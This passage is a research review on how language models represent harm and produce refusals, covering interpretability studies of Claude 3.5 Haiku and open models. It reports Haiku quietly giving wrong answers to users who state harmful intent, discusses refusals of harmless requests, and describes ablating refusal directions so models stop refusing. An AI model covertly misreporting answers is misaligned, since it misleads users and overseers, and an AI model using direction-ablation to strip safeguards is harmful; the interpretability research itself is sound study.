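The wording of a refusal is weak evidence of how Haiku represented the request. Chen and Lindsey traced why Haiku mentioned creating explosives when it refused a closely related but harmless question about bomb detection. The word "creating" came from the concept of a bomb combined with features for refusing, as if Haiku had already begun to refuse and was completing the sentence with something objectionable. When they suppressed the refusing features partway through the sentence, Haiku correctly named the topic as bomb detection, so it had represented the topic even though its refusal misdescribed it.

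### Giving the wrong answer to a harmful user

In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a way of withholding help that is less obvious than refusing. They gave Haiku 129 questions with two answer options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would score about 50%, so Haiku wasn't consistently choosing the wrong option.

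Ordinary attribution graphs can't explain this behavior because they treat attention patterns as fixed, and the choice between options depends on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had developed a way around the problem. An attention head computes a score for how strongly one token, the query, should draw on another, the key. If $W$ contains the head's weights, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the directions of features active on the two tokens, the score is

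$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\, (d_i^{\top} W d_j) + \text{constant and error terms}$$

Each term shows whether a pair of features raises or lowers attention. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, a query-side feature for needing to give an answer combines with a key-side "correct answer" feature. Certain heads then attend to the correct option and copy its letter into the reply.

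Goel and colleagues checked where this process went wrong. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, so the harmful statement hadn't changed which option Haiku represented as correct. The heads themselves often attended to the wrong option, so the error didn't come from a later layer reversing their choice.

The main cause was a single query-side feature, labeled "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, but a strong negative interaction with a key-side harm detection feature, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. It therefore reduced attention to options that seemed harmful. Suppressing this feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

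#### Why suppressing harm detection worked less well

When Goel and colleagues suppressed the harm detection feature on the correct option, accuracy didn't reliably recover, though you might expect suppressing either feature to stop the withholding if it depends on both. Strengthening the harm detection feature on the wrong option worked better, restoring accuracy to 81%, but they had to steer at earlier layers and more of them than for refuse and redirect.

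They offered several explanations. Haiku might assess harm across many layers before passing the result to the refuse and redirect feature, which would make harm detection harder to disable. They might also have needed to suppress several harm-related features to change which option seemed more harmful. Finally, their dictionary was incomplete, and the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct also interacted with refuse and redirect.

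A toy example shows how the second explanation could produce all of these results. Suppose being correct adds 1 to an option's attention score, and each unit of harm subtracts 1 while "refuse and redirect" is active. The correct option has three harm features, each with a strength of 1, and the wrong option has a total harm of 0.5.

| Intervention | Score, correct option | Score, wrong option | Toy model's choice | Haiku's accuracy |
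|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −0.5 | Wrong | 48.1% |
| Suppress refuse and redirect | 1 | 0 | Correct | 93% |
| Suppress one harm feature on the correct option | −1 | −0.5 | Wrong | No consistent recovery |
| Add 2 units of harm to the wrong option | −2 | −2.5 | Correct | 81% |

Harm fully determines the penalty in this example, but removing one harm feature doesn't change the answer, so the asymmetry is weak evidence for a switch. The asymmetry might also arise because the refuse and redirect features have more useful downstream connections for this task than the harm detection feature does. According to a later Anthropic update, a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change behavior.

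The 81% result is more informative because Haiku's choices followed the location of the harm signal. When the wrong option was made to seem harmful, Haiku avoided it and gave the right answer. This is close to what the readout account predicts, but it shows what "refuse and redirect" acts on once active, not what activates it. To find that out, researchers would need to suppress harm features on the user's statement of intent and measure whether "refuse and redirect" weakens.

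The base model answered all the questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the withholding appeared during post-training. Goel and colleagues left open whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

The mechanism may not be specific to multiple-choice questions or to harm. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined an answer selection head in Haiku on ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess was that the head copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, though they hadn't surveyed it systematically.

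Goel and colleagues also found that the "refuse and redirect" feature had a negative interaction with a feature for users listing medical symptoms. Haiku usually declines to diagnose such users and tells them to see a doctor. Asking for a diagnosis is hardly harmful in the way planning a crime is. Unless Haiku represents an amateur diagnosis as a kind of harm, the "refuse and redirect" feature is connected to at least two different reasons for withholding an answer, which makes it more like a switch than a readout of harm alone.

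## How harm information reaches the refusal signal and how much of it is used

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku cover individual prompts in one commercial model. Several groups have looked for the same path from harm to refusal in open models by measuring what whole layers add to the residual stream across many requests. They found roughly where harm becomes detectable and which parts of the network turn that information into a refusal. It is harder to tell how much of the refusal signal comes from harm, and only one research program has tried to measure this directly.

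### From attention to MLPs

In each layer, the attention heads add to the residual stream first, followed by the neurons of the multilayer perceptron (MLP). In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the two additions separately in 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and the 18 chat models made from them. The models have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

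To measure harm detection, they trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each addition. If the later probe separates harmful from harmless prompts better, the addition has made harm easier to read. To measure refusal, they applied the model's final vocabulary readout to the stream partway through the network, which shows what words the model would favor if it stopped there. Their refusal score is

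$$S(x) = \log \sum_{w \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_w(x)} \;-\; \log \sum_{w \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_w(x)}$$

where $z_w(x)$ is the model's score for the word $w$. A component writes toward refusal if $S$ rises when its output enters the stream. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average rise on harmless prompts from the average rise on harmful ones, so a component that pushes equally toward refusal on every prompt scores zero.

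Attention made harm easier to read, mostly in the early layers, while the MLPs had almost no effect or made it slightly harder to read. But in all 18 chat models, the MLPs wrote more harm-dependent refusal evidence than attention did, and typically about 64% of their positive contribution came from the last quarter of the layers.

This effect may appear late partly because of how it is measured. The measure depends on the words a reply would begin with, and models tend to determine particular words in their last layers, whatever the topic. The late MLPs may therefore be converting a decision to refuse into words like "I'm sorry" rather than making the decision.

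The same doubt applies to a result for six models that reason in writing before they answer. Harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little toward refusal until just before the answer. A model is unlikely to start an apology mid-reasoning, so a score based on the opening words of a refusal would probably be low there even if refusal was already determined.

#### Testing the link

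Weng and colleagues tested whether the late writing depends on the early detection, using 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They copied the harmful prompt's attention outputs at a few chosen layers into the run on the harmless prompt, and measured the effect $T$ on the final refusal score. Then they repeated the run while holding some of the later MLPs at their original outputs. If this reduces the effect by $B$, then $B/T$ estimates the share of the effect that passes through those MLPs. They also did the reverse, copying from harmless prompts into harmful ones.

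| Model, with reasoning off | Share blocked, harmful into harmless | Share blocked, harmless into harmful | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts: original, attention copied, MLPs also held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | no clear effect to block | 11, 24, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% | 11, 39, 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 87% | 14, 58, 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% | 29, 29, 31 |

In three of the four models, most of the measurable effect passed through the later MLPs, and holding those MLPs fixed also undid most of the extra refusals. The exception was Qwen3.5, which didn't refuse more often when the attention outputs were copied either. Harm information may reach refusal by another path in that model, or at layers the researchers didn't choose.

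Holding later attention outputs fixed reduced the effect much less than holding later MLP outputs fixed. On a separate set of pairs, it removed 19% of the effect in Gemma but increased it in Llama and Qwen3. The choice of MLP layers mattered less than you might expect. When harmful outputs were copied into harmless prompts, holding a random selection of later MLPs fixed blocked 30% of the effect in Qwen3, 49% in Llama and 74% in Gemma.

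This is good evidence that refusal depends on information that attention supplies and MLPs process. But the attention outputs from a harmful prompt carry its topic and wording as well as its harmfulness. In the cue-reading toy network, copying the number for alarming words into a harmless prompt would also cause a refusal, and holding the unit at its original output would block that refusal. The experiment therefore identifies the path, but it doesn't show that the information passed along it is harmfulness rather than topic or wording.

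#### A constant push toward refusal

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, seem at first to contradict this division of labor. They took the standard refusal direction at a layer about halfway through four chat models and worked out how much each earlier component contributed to it. If $d$ is the difference in means and $d_c$ is the same difference calculated from the output of component $c$ alone, the contribution is

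$$\alpha_c = \frac{d_c \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

In all four models, the largest individual contributions came from attention. The MLPs generally pushed toward refusal by similar amounts on harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention components pushed toward refusal on harmful prompts and either had little effect or pushed against refusal on harmless ones.

The two studies are compatible because they looked at different parts of the network. Siu and colleagues measured only the layers before the chosen layer, whereas most of the MLP writing that Weng and colleagues found came near the end of the network. Attention may bring harm-dependent information into the refusal direction in the middle layers, and later MLPs may then turn it into the words of a refusal. Neither study tested this combined account.

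Adding the same amount to the refusal signal on every prompt changes how much evidence of harm the model needs before it refuses. Suppose a model refuses when the signal exceeds 3, and the MLPs always add 2. Attention then has to add more than 1 to cause a refusal. If the MLPs added 2.8, even weak evidence of harm would be enough. Some mistaken refusals could therefore come from a large constant contribution by the MLPs rather than a serious misclassification of the request.

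#### A head that starts the process

Attention outputs combine the work of many heads. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for individual heads that connect detection with refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using matched pairs of sensitive and acceptable prompts. Some pairs were about harmful requests and others about topics that the Chinese government censors. In Qwen3-8B, a detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17 then attends mainly to the sensitive word, or to ordinary punctuation if the prompt is acceptable. When Frank disabled this head, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to refusal.

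The head ranked only 292nd of 1,152 by its direct contribution to refusal words. Researchers who look only for components that directly contribute to those words could easily miss those that carry information about the request.

The effects of single heads were small, however. Frank found that replacing the Qwen head's output on sensitive prompts with its output on the matched acceptable ones closed 1.1% of the gap between the prompts in how unlikely an ordinary answer was. The replacement closed 3.4% of the gap for the best candidate in Phi and 8.5% in Gemma. Phi still refused all 30 test prompts with its head disabled. Refusal in these models evidently doesn't depend on one connection.

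A head that attends to a sensitive word might be responding to the word itself or to its meaning in context. Frank found that a keyword's detection score changed with how the prompt framed it, which is some evidence against a simple keyword trigger.

### One harm signal in several languages

Chat models often refuse a request in English but comply with it in a language less common in their training. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* studies this in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The researchers translated matched harmful and benign prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and found a harm direction for each language.

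At layer 11, these directions were nearly the same, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and an Indian language and 0.95 between two Indian languages. The researchers concluded that the uneven refusals aren't caused by a failure to detect harm. That is probably right, but the harmful and benign averages were further apart in English (37.4) than in the other languages (22 to 25), so a weaker harm signal in those languages could still be part of the explanation.

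The researchers also found a refusal direction by comparing activations when the model refused with activations when it complied. Its average cosine with the harm direction was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer, but steering shows that the two are connected. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 while the model wrote each token made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the benign ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. Sarvam therefore behaves like the harm-reading toy network, in which a harm direction perpendicular to the refusal direction controls refusal.

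Steering was also less effective at later layers, causing refusals in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. This suggests that the later layers depend on a result the model has already computed.

#### Harm information that travels through the text

Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the network, which produces one token, raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.70 at layer 10 and 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at the output. The researchers concluded that refusal develops over the course of generation.

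Applying this result to models that answer immediately is risky. Sarvam reasons in writing first, so the next word it would write is rarely a refusal word. The harm direction may work by changing this reasoning, which the model then reads as it continues. In that case, information about harm would reach the refusal partly through the model's own text, and measurements of a single pass would miss this. The researchers acknowledged that their account may not hold for models without written reasoning. They checked some other results on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which doesn't reason in writing, but not this one.

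Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, so its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and only a few groups process each token. In the last layer, the experts pushed strongly toward refusal (an estimated effect of +9.5) and attention pushed almost as strongly against it (−8.9). Qwen3-30B-A3B had a similar pair of opposing contributions.

The experts most associated with harm also became more specific to each language. The overlap between the English and Indian-language lists (shared experts as a fraction of all experts on either list) fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18. The same harm signal may therefore reach refusal through different neurons in each language. If training strengthened these connections mostly in English, refusal could be a readout of harm in every language and still be unreliable in some.

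### What happens after the refusal direction is present

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B along refusal directions and traced how the change spread through later layers. They estimated the importance of every connection between one component's output and a later component's input, and found that keeping only the most important 8–11% preserved about 85% of the effect of steering.

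Cheng and colleagues then froze either the attention scores or the information that heads copy at their unsteered values, and separately tested the MLPs:

| Intervention during steering | Average loss of steering's effect |
|---|---|
| Freeze the attention scores | 8.8% |
| Freeze the information that heads copy | 64% |
| Remove the steering vector from the MLPs' inputs | 45% |

The refusal direction mostly changes what attention heads copy, not where they attend. In Haiku's wrong answers to harmful users, by contrast, the "refuse and redirect" feature worked by moving attention away from the correct option. Openly refusing and quietly withholding the correct answer may use different mechanisms.

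To see what a head contributes, Cheng and colleagues calculated its response to the steering vector $s$ alone:

$$v_h = (s \odot \gamma)\, W_h$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales each number, as the model does before attention, and $W_h$ contains the weights with which head $h$ copies information. Applying the vocabulary readout to $v_h$ often gave meaningful words, even when applying it to $s$ did not. One head in Gemma gave words for refusal, "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another gave a word for harm, "malignant". These examples came from each head's 20 highest-scoring words, so they are only illustrative.

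The researchers also trained two other kinds of refusal vector in Gemma and Llama. These had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other and with the difference-in-means vector, but about 90% of the important connections overlapped. A set of connections found with one vector also worked for the others. Quite different directions can therefore produce refusals through largely the same connections.

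### Copying part of a request's meaning

Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure which information refusal uses, mainly in OLMo-3-7B. The obvious approach would be to check how much of the refusal direction lies within a set of directions for moral concepts. But this comparison is unreliable at the template token where the model decides how to reply, because the activations there vary in few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

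$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal axis. If the variance is spread equally over 10 axes and is zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10. It was 14.7 at OLMo's decision token and above 40 at the tokens of the request.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a projection test at the decision token failed to distinguish known moral directions from random ones. The moral directions had projections of only 0.40 to 0.47 onto the space formed by the other moral directions, while random directions matched to the activations reached 0.56 at their 95th percentile. The test therefore can't show that the refusal direction isn't moral.

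Reblitz-Richardson therefore used interchange patching, which changes the activations instead of comparing angles:

1. Collect pairs of moral and neutral sentences, such as one about a driver who helps a fallen cyclist and one about a driver who waits for a light. Find the $k$ directions along which the pairs differ most. These form the moral subspace.
2. Write pairs of requests that have similar wording but differ in harmfulness, such as planning to embezzle from an employer and planning to handle the employer's money honestly.
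3. Run the model on one request, but replace the part of its activation $x$ that lies in the moral subspace with the corresponding part from the other request. If $P_k$ projects onto the subspace, the new activation is $x' = x + P_k(x_{\text{pair}} - x)$.
4. Measure the change in the projection onto the refusal direction, and separately onto a direction for moral judgment, which distinguishes approval from disapproval.
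5. Divide by the change from copying the whole activation.

The result is the transfer coefficient:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change when copying } k \text{ directions}}{\text{change when copying everything}}$$

A value of 0 means that the copied directions carry none of the effect, and 1 means that they carry all of it. Reblitz-Richardson used 23 pairs of requests at first and later added 19 more:

| Directions copied, $k$ | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer, 42 pairs (95% interval) |
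|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Copying only the harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, while copying random directions had almost no effect. As the moral subspace grew, judgment depended on more of it, but refusal transfer stayed near or below the level for harm alone. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that OLMo's refusal depends on how the model represents harm and on little else that it represents about morality.

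The values for $k = 1$ are near zero, so the direction along which moral and neutral sentences differed most had almost no effect on refusal or judgment.

### Does OLMo's refusal read harm?

The harm direction's transfer of 0.33 leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained. Even the largest version of the moral subspace contains only about 24% of the effect. If the effects of the two added up, they would account for at most 0.33 + 0.24 = 0.57 of the total. The two overlap, so the true share is probably lower, and around half of what moves the refusal signal may come from neither.

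Some of the remainder could still be harm information, because a single averaged direction may miss much of what the model represents about specific harms such as fraud or poison. Some could also come from differences in wording between the paired requests, since the embezzlement request mentions not getting caught and the honest one mentions clean records. Part of the refusal signal may also have already formed by the point of the patch, because heads from layer 11 onward write along the refusal direction. Copying that part would move the signal without involving harm information.

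A toy example shows why the flat curve doesn't settle the matter. Suppose each activation has three numbers, for harm, dishonesty and suspicious wording. A harmful request gives (2, 2, 2) and its harmless pair gives (0, 0, 0). The refusal signal is the harm number plus twice the wording number, and the judgment signal is harm plus dishonesty. Copying from the harmless request then gives:

| Part copied | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer |
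|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Harm and dishonesty | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Suspicious wording | 0.67 | 0 |

Refusal transfer levels off at the value for harm, as in OLMo, but this model's refusal depends mainly on wording. The flat curve therefore shows that refusal depends little on the other moral directions, not that it depends mainly on harm.

Even within the moral subspace, harm may explain only about half of the effect on the refusal signal. In the original 23 pairs, copying a three-dimensional moral subspace changed the signal by −0.0282, and copying the harm direction changed it by nearly as much, −0.0261. But when Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the subspace and copied the rest, the signal still changed by −0.0133. This change is smaller than the 0.0238 that the experiment could reliably detect, so the size of the non-harm part is uncertain.

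The difference between judgment and refusal is also uncertain. In the combined data, the moral subspace carried a 0.21 higher share of the full effect for judgment than for refusal, but the 95% interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The set of judgment pairs also stayed the same when the refusal experiment grew.

The gap between refusal transfer and judgment transfer also depends on the layer. The main results are for layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo's refusal transfer was 0.43 and its judgment transfer was 0.53, so most of the gap was gone. Refusal may use more moral information at layer 12 than the main experiment suggests.

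#### What the refusal projection measures

All of these figures describe changes in a projection, not in whether OLMo refused. On a set of requests graded by severity, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe, compared with 58–62% of harmful requests in other tests. Reblitz-Richardson argued that a low rate is expected if refusal responds to surface signs of harm instead of the user's intentions. If so, the harm signal is closer to a cue than to a judgment about the request, which weakens the case for calling refusal a readout.

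A larger projection onto the refusal direction at layer 16 doesn't reliably mean that OLMo is more likely to refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from that layer's output, the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. It began refusing 33 requests that it had answered and began answering 17 that it had refused. Removing random directions didn't change which requests it refused. The refusal direction clearly matters, though, because editing it out of the model's weights, at a different layer, eliminated refusals on another test set.

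Reblitz-Richardson also found no components that simply pass harm information on to the refusal direction. The strongest head accounted for about 12% of the attention heads' specific contribution to that direction, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the total written to the direction. None of the ten strongest heads read mainly harm or mainly moral content, and their cosines with the harm direction were at most 0.26. Harm might still affect these heads in combination, so this is weaker evidence than the patching results.

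Interchange patching has a more general weakness. As Reblitz-Richardson noted, earlier work found that patching a subspace can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. The random directions show that the effect is specific to the chosen subspace, but they don't rule out that it depends on such pathways.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

OLMo is the only model for which Reblitz-Richardson ran the full series of patches and repeated it on new pairs. Smaller tests on three other models gave different answers:

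| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Harm direction alone | What refusal seems to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Harm, plus much that is unexplained |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not reported | Unclear |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Broad moral information |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.12 higher | 0.38 | Unresolved |
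| GPT-OSS-20B | not measured | not measured | not measured | Probably harm, from correlations |

In Llama, the moral subspace carried most of the effect on refusal, about the same share as for judgment. A broader description of harm didn't explain this, since four harm directions captured no more of the relevant moral information than four directions based on positive and negative sentiment. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Llama's refusal looks more like a readout than OLMo's does, but of a broader concept than harm.

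Testing only a late layer of Llama could also give the wrong answer. At layer 16, copying in harmful content raised the refusal signal, but copying in harmless content didn't reliably lower it, which could suggest that removing harm has no effect on refusal. At layers 8, 12 and 14, harmless content did lower the signal. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusal is already determined before layer 16.

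Qwen's result falls between the other two. Its refusal used more than the single harm direction, but with only 19 pairs, the interval for the gap between judgment and refusal ran from −0.04 to 0.25. Reblitz-Richardson called this indeterminate but described OLMo at layer 12 as reading harm, even though the gap there was slightly smaller. By the same standard, the OLMo result should probably count as indeterminate too.

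The evidence for GPT-OSS consists of cosines and a small behavioral test. While the model was reasoning, the cosine between its refusal and harm directions was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for the moral subspace without harm. In the behavioral test, Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, and the model refused in all seven cases. Arguments in the other direction changed its response in 6 of 10. The model's refusals therefore seem to follow its stated assessment of harm. However, the sample argument for refusing also concluded that "the safe action is to decline", so the model may have been following that conclusion instead.

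## Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Most of the experiments so far compared harmful requests with harmless ones. But chat models also decline many harmless requests, because they lack the information or ability to fulfill them or because the requests are unclear. If the refusal direction is a readout of harm, it should play no part in these refusals. If it drives them too, its value can't mean "this request is harmful", and it looks more like a shared output switch that any reason for declining can turn on.

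Steering is poor evidence of whether a refusal direction represents harm, because adding a large enough multiple of a direction can cause a refusal whatever the direction normally represents. A better test is to remove a direction found with harmful requests and check whether the model still refuses the harmless requests it refused before.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues studied refusal in chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concern safety or policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice. Four have nothing to do with safety: requests that treat the model as a person, need an ability it lacks (such as transcribing audio), leave out essential information or have no determinate answer. The last set, from XSTest, concerns mistaken refusals of safe requests.

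For each set, they found a difference in means between prompts to decline and benign prompts. In Gemma, the directions ranged from nearly identical to nearly perpendicular:

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Missing ability and no determinate answer | 0.80 |
| General safety and crime | 0.73 |
| General safety and treating the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General safety and missing information | 0.13 |

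Separate samples from the same category gave directions with average cosine similarities above 0.95, so chance doesn't explain the differences. Topic doesn't fully explain them either, since prompts about politics and law appeared in all 11 sets.

The source of the prompts may explain more. For ten of the sets, the benign prompts came from one collection, WildGuardMix, while most of the prompts to decline came from others, so the directions also contain differences between the collections. The direction for safety requests from CoCoNot, another collection, was closer to the one for CoCoNot's indeterminate questions (0.72) than to the one for WildGuardMix's safety requests (0.66).

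With strong steering, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of prompts, harmful or benign. They differed more at a lower strength, where the safety, policy and XSTest directions made it refuse 96–100% of benign prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47–71%. Joad and colleagues acknowledged that the near-identical behavior occurs at high strengths.

The stated reason for refusing also varied with the direction. A model steered along the direction for being treated as a person answered a question about stealing money from an old lady by saying that it was an AI and couldn't steal. On 25 harmful prompts, Gemma's refusals all cited the model's limitations under this direction and all cited safety under several safety directions. In Llama, safety was the most common reason under both kinds of direction.

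#### Removing a safety direction

The ablation results are more relevant to what the direction represents. Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on requests it had previously refused. Gemma then answered nearly all the requests about crime and hate speech. It also answered more than half of those unrelated to safety, still refusing 34–45% depending on the category.

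Joad and colleagues emphasized the refusals that remained, which suggest that a model can also refuse without this direction. The refusals that disappeared are more of a problem for the idea that the direction represents harm, because part of it seems to serve refusals of any kind. The direction may still contain information about harm, since a difference in means can mix harm with refusal, as in the first toy example.

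The size of that part is uncertain. In another test, they used a direction from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts in WildGuardMix:

| Model | Safety, policy and XSTest refusals stopped | Other refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 76% |

The Llama figures are the least certain, because Llama was tested on prompts that a Qwen model had refused. The results also depend heavily on which prompts are used to find the direction. Ablating a different direction derived from WildGuardMix stopped only 2% of Gemma's refusals. Ablating the direction for being treated as a person stopped fewer than 1%, although adding it made Gemma refuse almost everything. That direction is therefore sufficient for refusal but evidently not necessary, even for most refusals of the kind used to find it.

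#### A shared core of features

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues looked at SAE features at the token just before the reply. For each of 11 sets of prompts, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) whose activity rose most often on refused prompts compared with answered ones. In each of three layers, about 880 features were on all 11 lists. They described these features as a shared core, supplemented by others for particular topics and styles of refusal.

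That overlap may be inflated. An SAE activates few features on any one token, so many of the 1,000 could have been inactive on nearly every prompt. Ties among those features could then put the same ones on every list. Ten of the lists also used the same benign prompts.

One individual feature had requests for malware and private information among its top examples in the crime set, and requests to transcribe attached media in the set about missing abilities. Harm can't be what these requests have in common, but the coming refusal could be. Joad and colleagues measured the features so late, however, that this is little evidence of what triggered the refusals.

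### Missing knowledge and safety

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the prompts differ in so many ways. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. For example:

| Reason to refuse | Question the model refuses | Matched question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Phone number of a fictional character | Phone number of the Library of Congress |
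| Safety | Phone number of a resident in the user's building | Phone number of the building's management office |

Models usually learn knowledge refusals and safety refusals from different data and at different stages of training. Son and colleagues therefore also trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B under one protocol, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. They kept only the question sets in which all six models, original and retrained, refused or answered each question as intended.

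Subtracting the average activation on the answered questions from the average on the refused ones gave a direction for each of the two reasons for refusal. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70–0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. It was slightly higher in the original models than in the retrained ones, so the shared training protocol didn't create the overlap.

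Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, along the average of the two, and a remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the remainder 0.32–0.39. These numbers add nothing to the cosine $c$, because for two directions of length 1 the parts always have lengths

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would have a common part with a length of 0.71.

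A classifier trained to separate refused from answered safety questions was 80–86% accurate on the knowledge questions. One trained on the knowledge questions was only 58–63% accurate on the safety questions, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues concluded that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the question is answerable.

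The subject matter of the questions may explain some of this. In both rows of the phone-number example, the refused question is about a person and the answered one is about an organization, so part of the common direction could represent that difference. The knowledge questions also share topics with the safety questions, which include surveillance, forgery and malware. A model may represent a request for a fictional person's phone number as slightly invasive as well as unanswerable. If so, a classifier for sensitive requests would partly work on the knowledge questions, but a classifier for fictional people would be of little use on the safety questions.

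#### Committing before giving a reason

The two kinds of refusal differed much more in the last layers. When Son and colleagues applied the vocabulary readout there, the common direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated "presently" and "based" from "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues called this "commit-then-specify", because the model seems to commit to refusing and then specify the grounds.

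This is a plausible description of how the wording develops, but it can't fully explain why the model refuses, because something about the question must have caused the commitment to refuse. The asymmetry between the classifiers was also present from early layers, so information specific to each kind of refusal was probably there all along, and the late layers may mainly turn it into words.

### Refusing by default

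Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologized that it had no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace this knowledge refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names promoted this group, and so did features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant. The "can't answer" features therefore seem to be on by default.

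When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Haiku refuses knowledge questions by default unless something suppresses the refusal. This is nearly the reverse of how it handles harmful requests, which it refuses only after harm features become active.

Suppose conversations contribute 1 to the "can't answer" signal, an unfamiliar name contributes another 1, and features for a known person subtract up to 3. The signal for Batkin is 1 + 1 = 2. For Jordan the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, but a feature's activation can't be negative, so the signal is 0.

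Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

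This refusal looks like a readout of a concept other than harm, though that concept may be familiarity rather than knowledge. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he didn't write. Several of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made Haiku decline. Recognizing a name usually goes with knowing something about the person, much as alarming words usually go with harm, but here the familiar name was a misleading cue.

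### Apology, politeness and the word "As"

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 402 incorrectly and declined 147. All 147 of the declined questions were about events after its training data ended. Kazei concluded that this model answers by default rather than refusing, and that a cue about dates seems to trigger its refusals.

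The model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A direction that separated these refusals from wrong answers was closely tied to this phrase. When Kazei applied the vocabulary readout to the direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as".

Most of the SAE features in this direction concern tones such as apology and politeness. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, even though they contained no apologetic words, and steering along it never made a reply open with "Sorry" or "Oops". Adding the feature for "As" did have the expected effect, changing the most likely first word to a refusal opening on all 30 questions tested, which Qwen had originally answered incorrectly.

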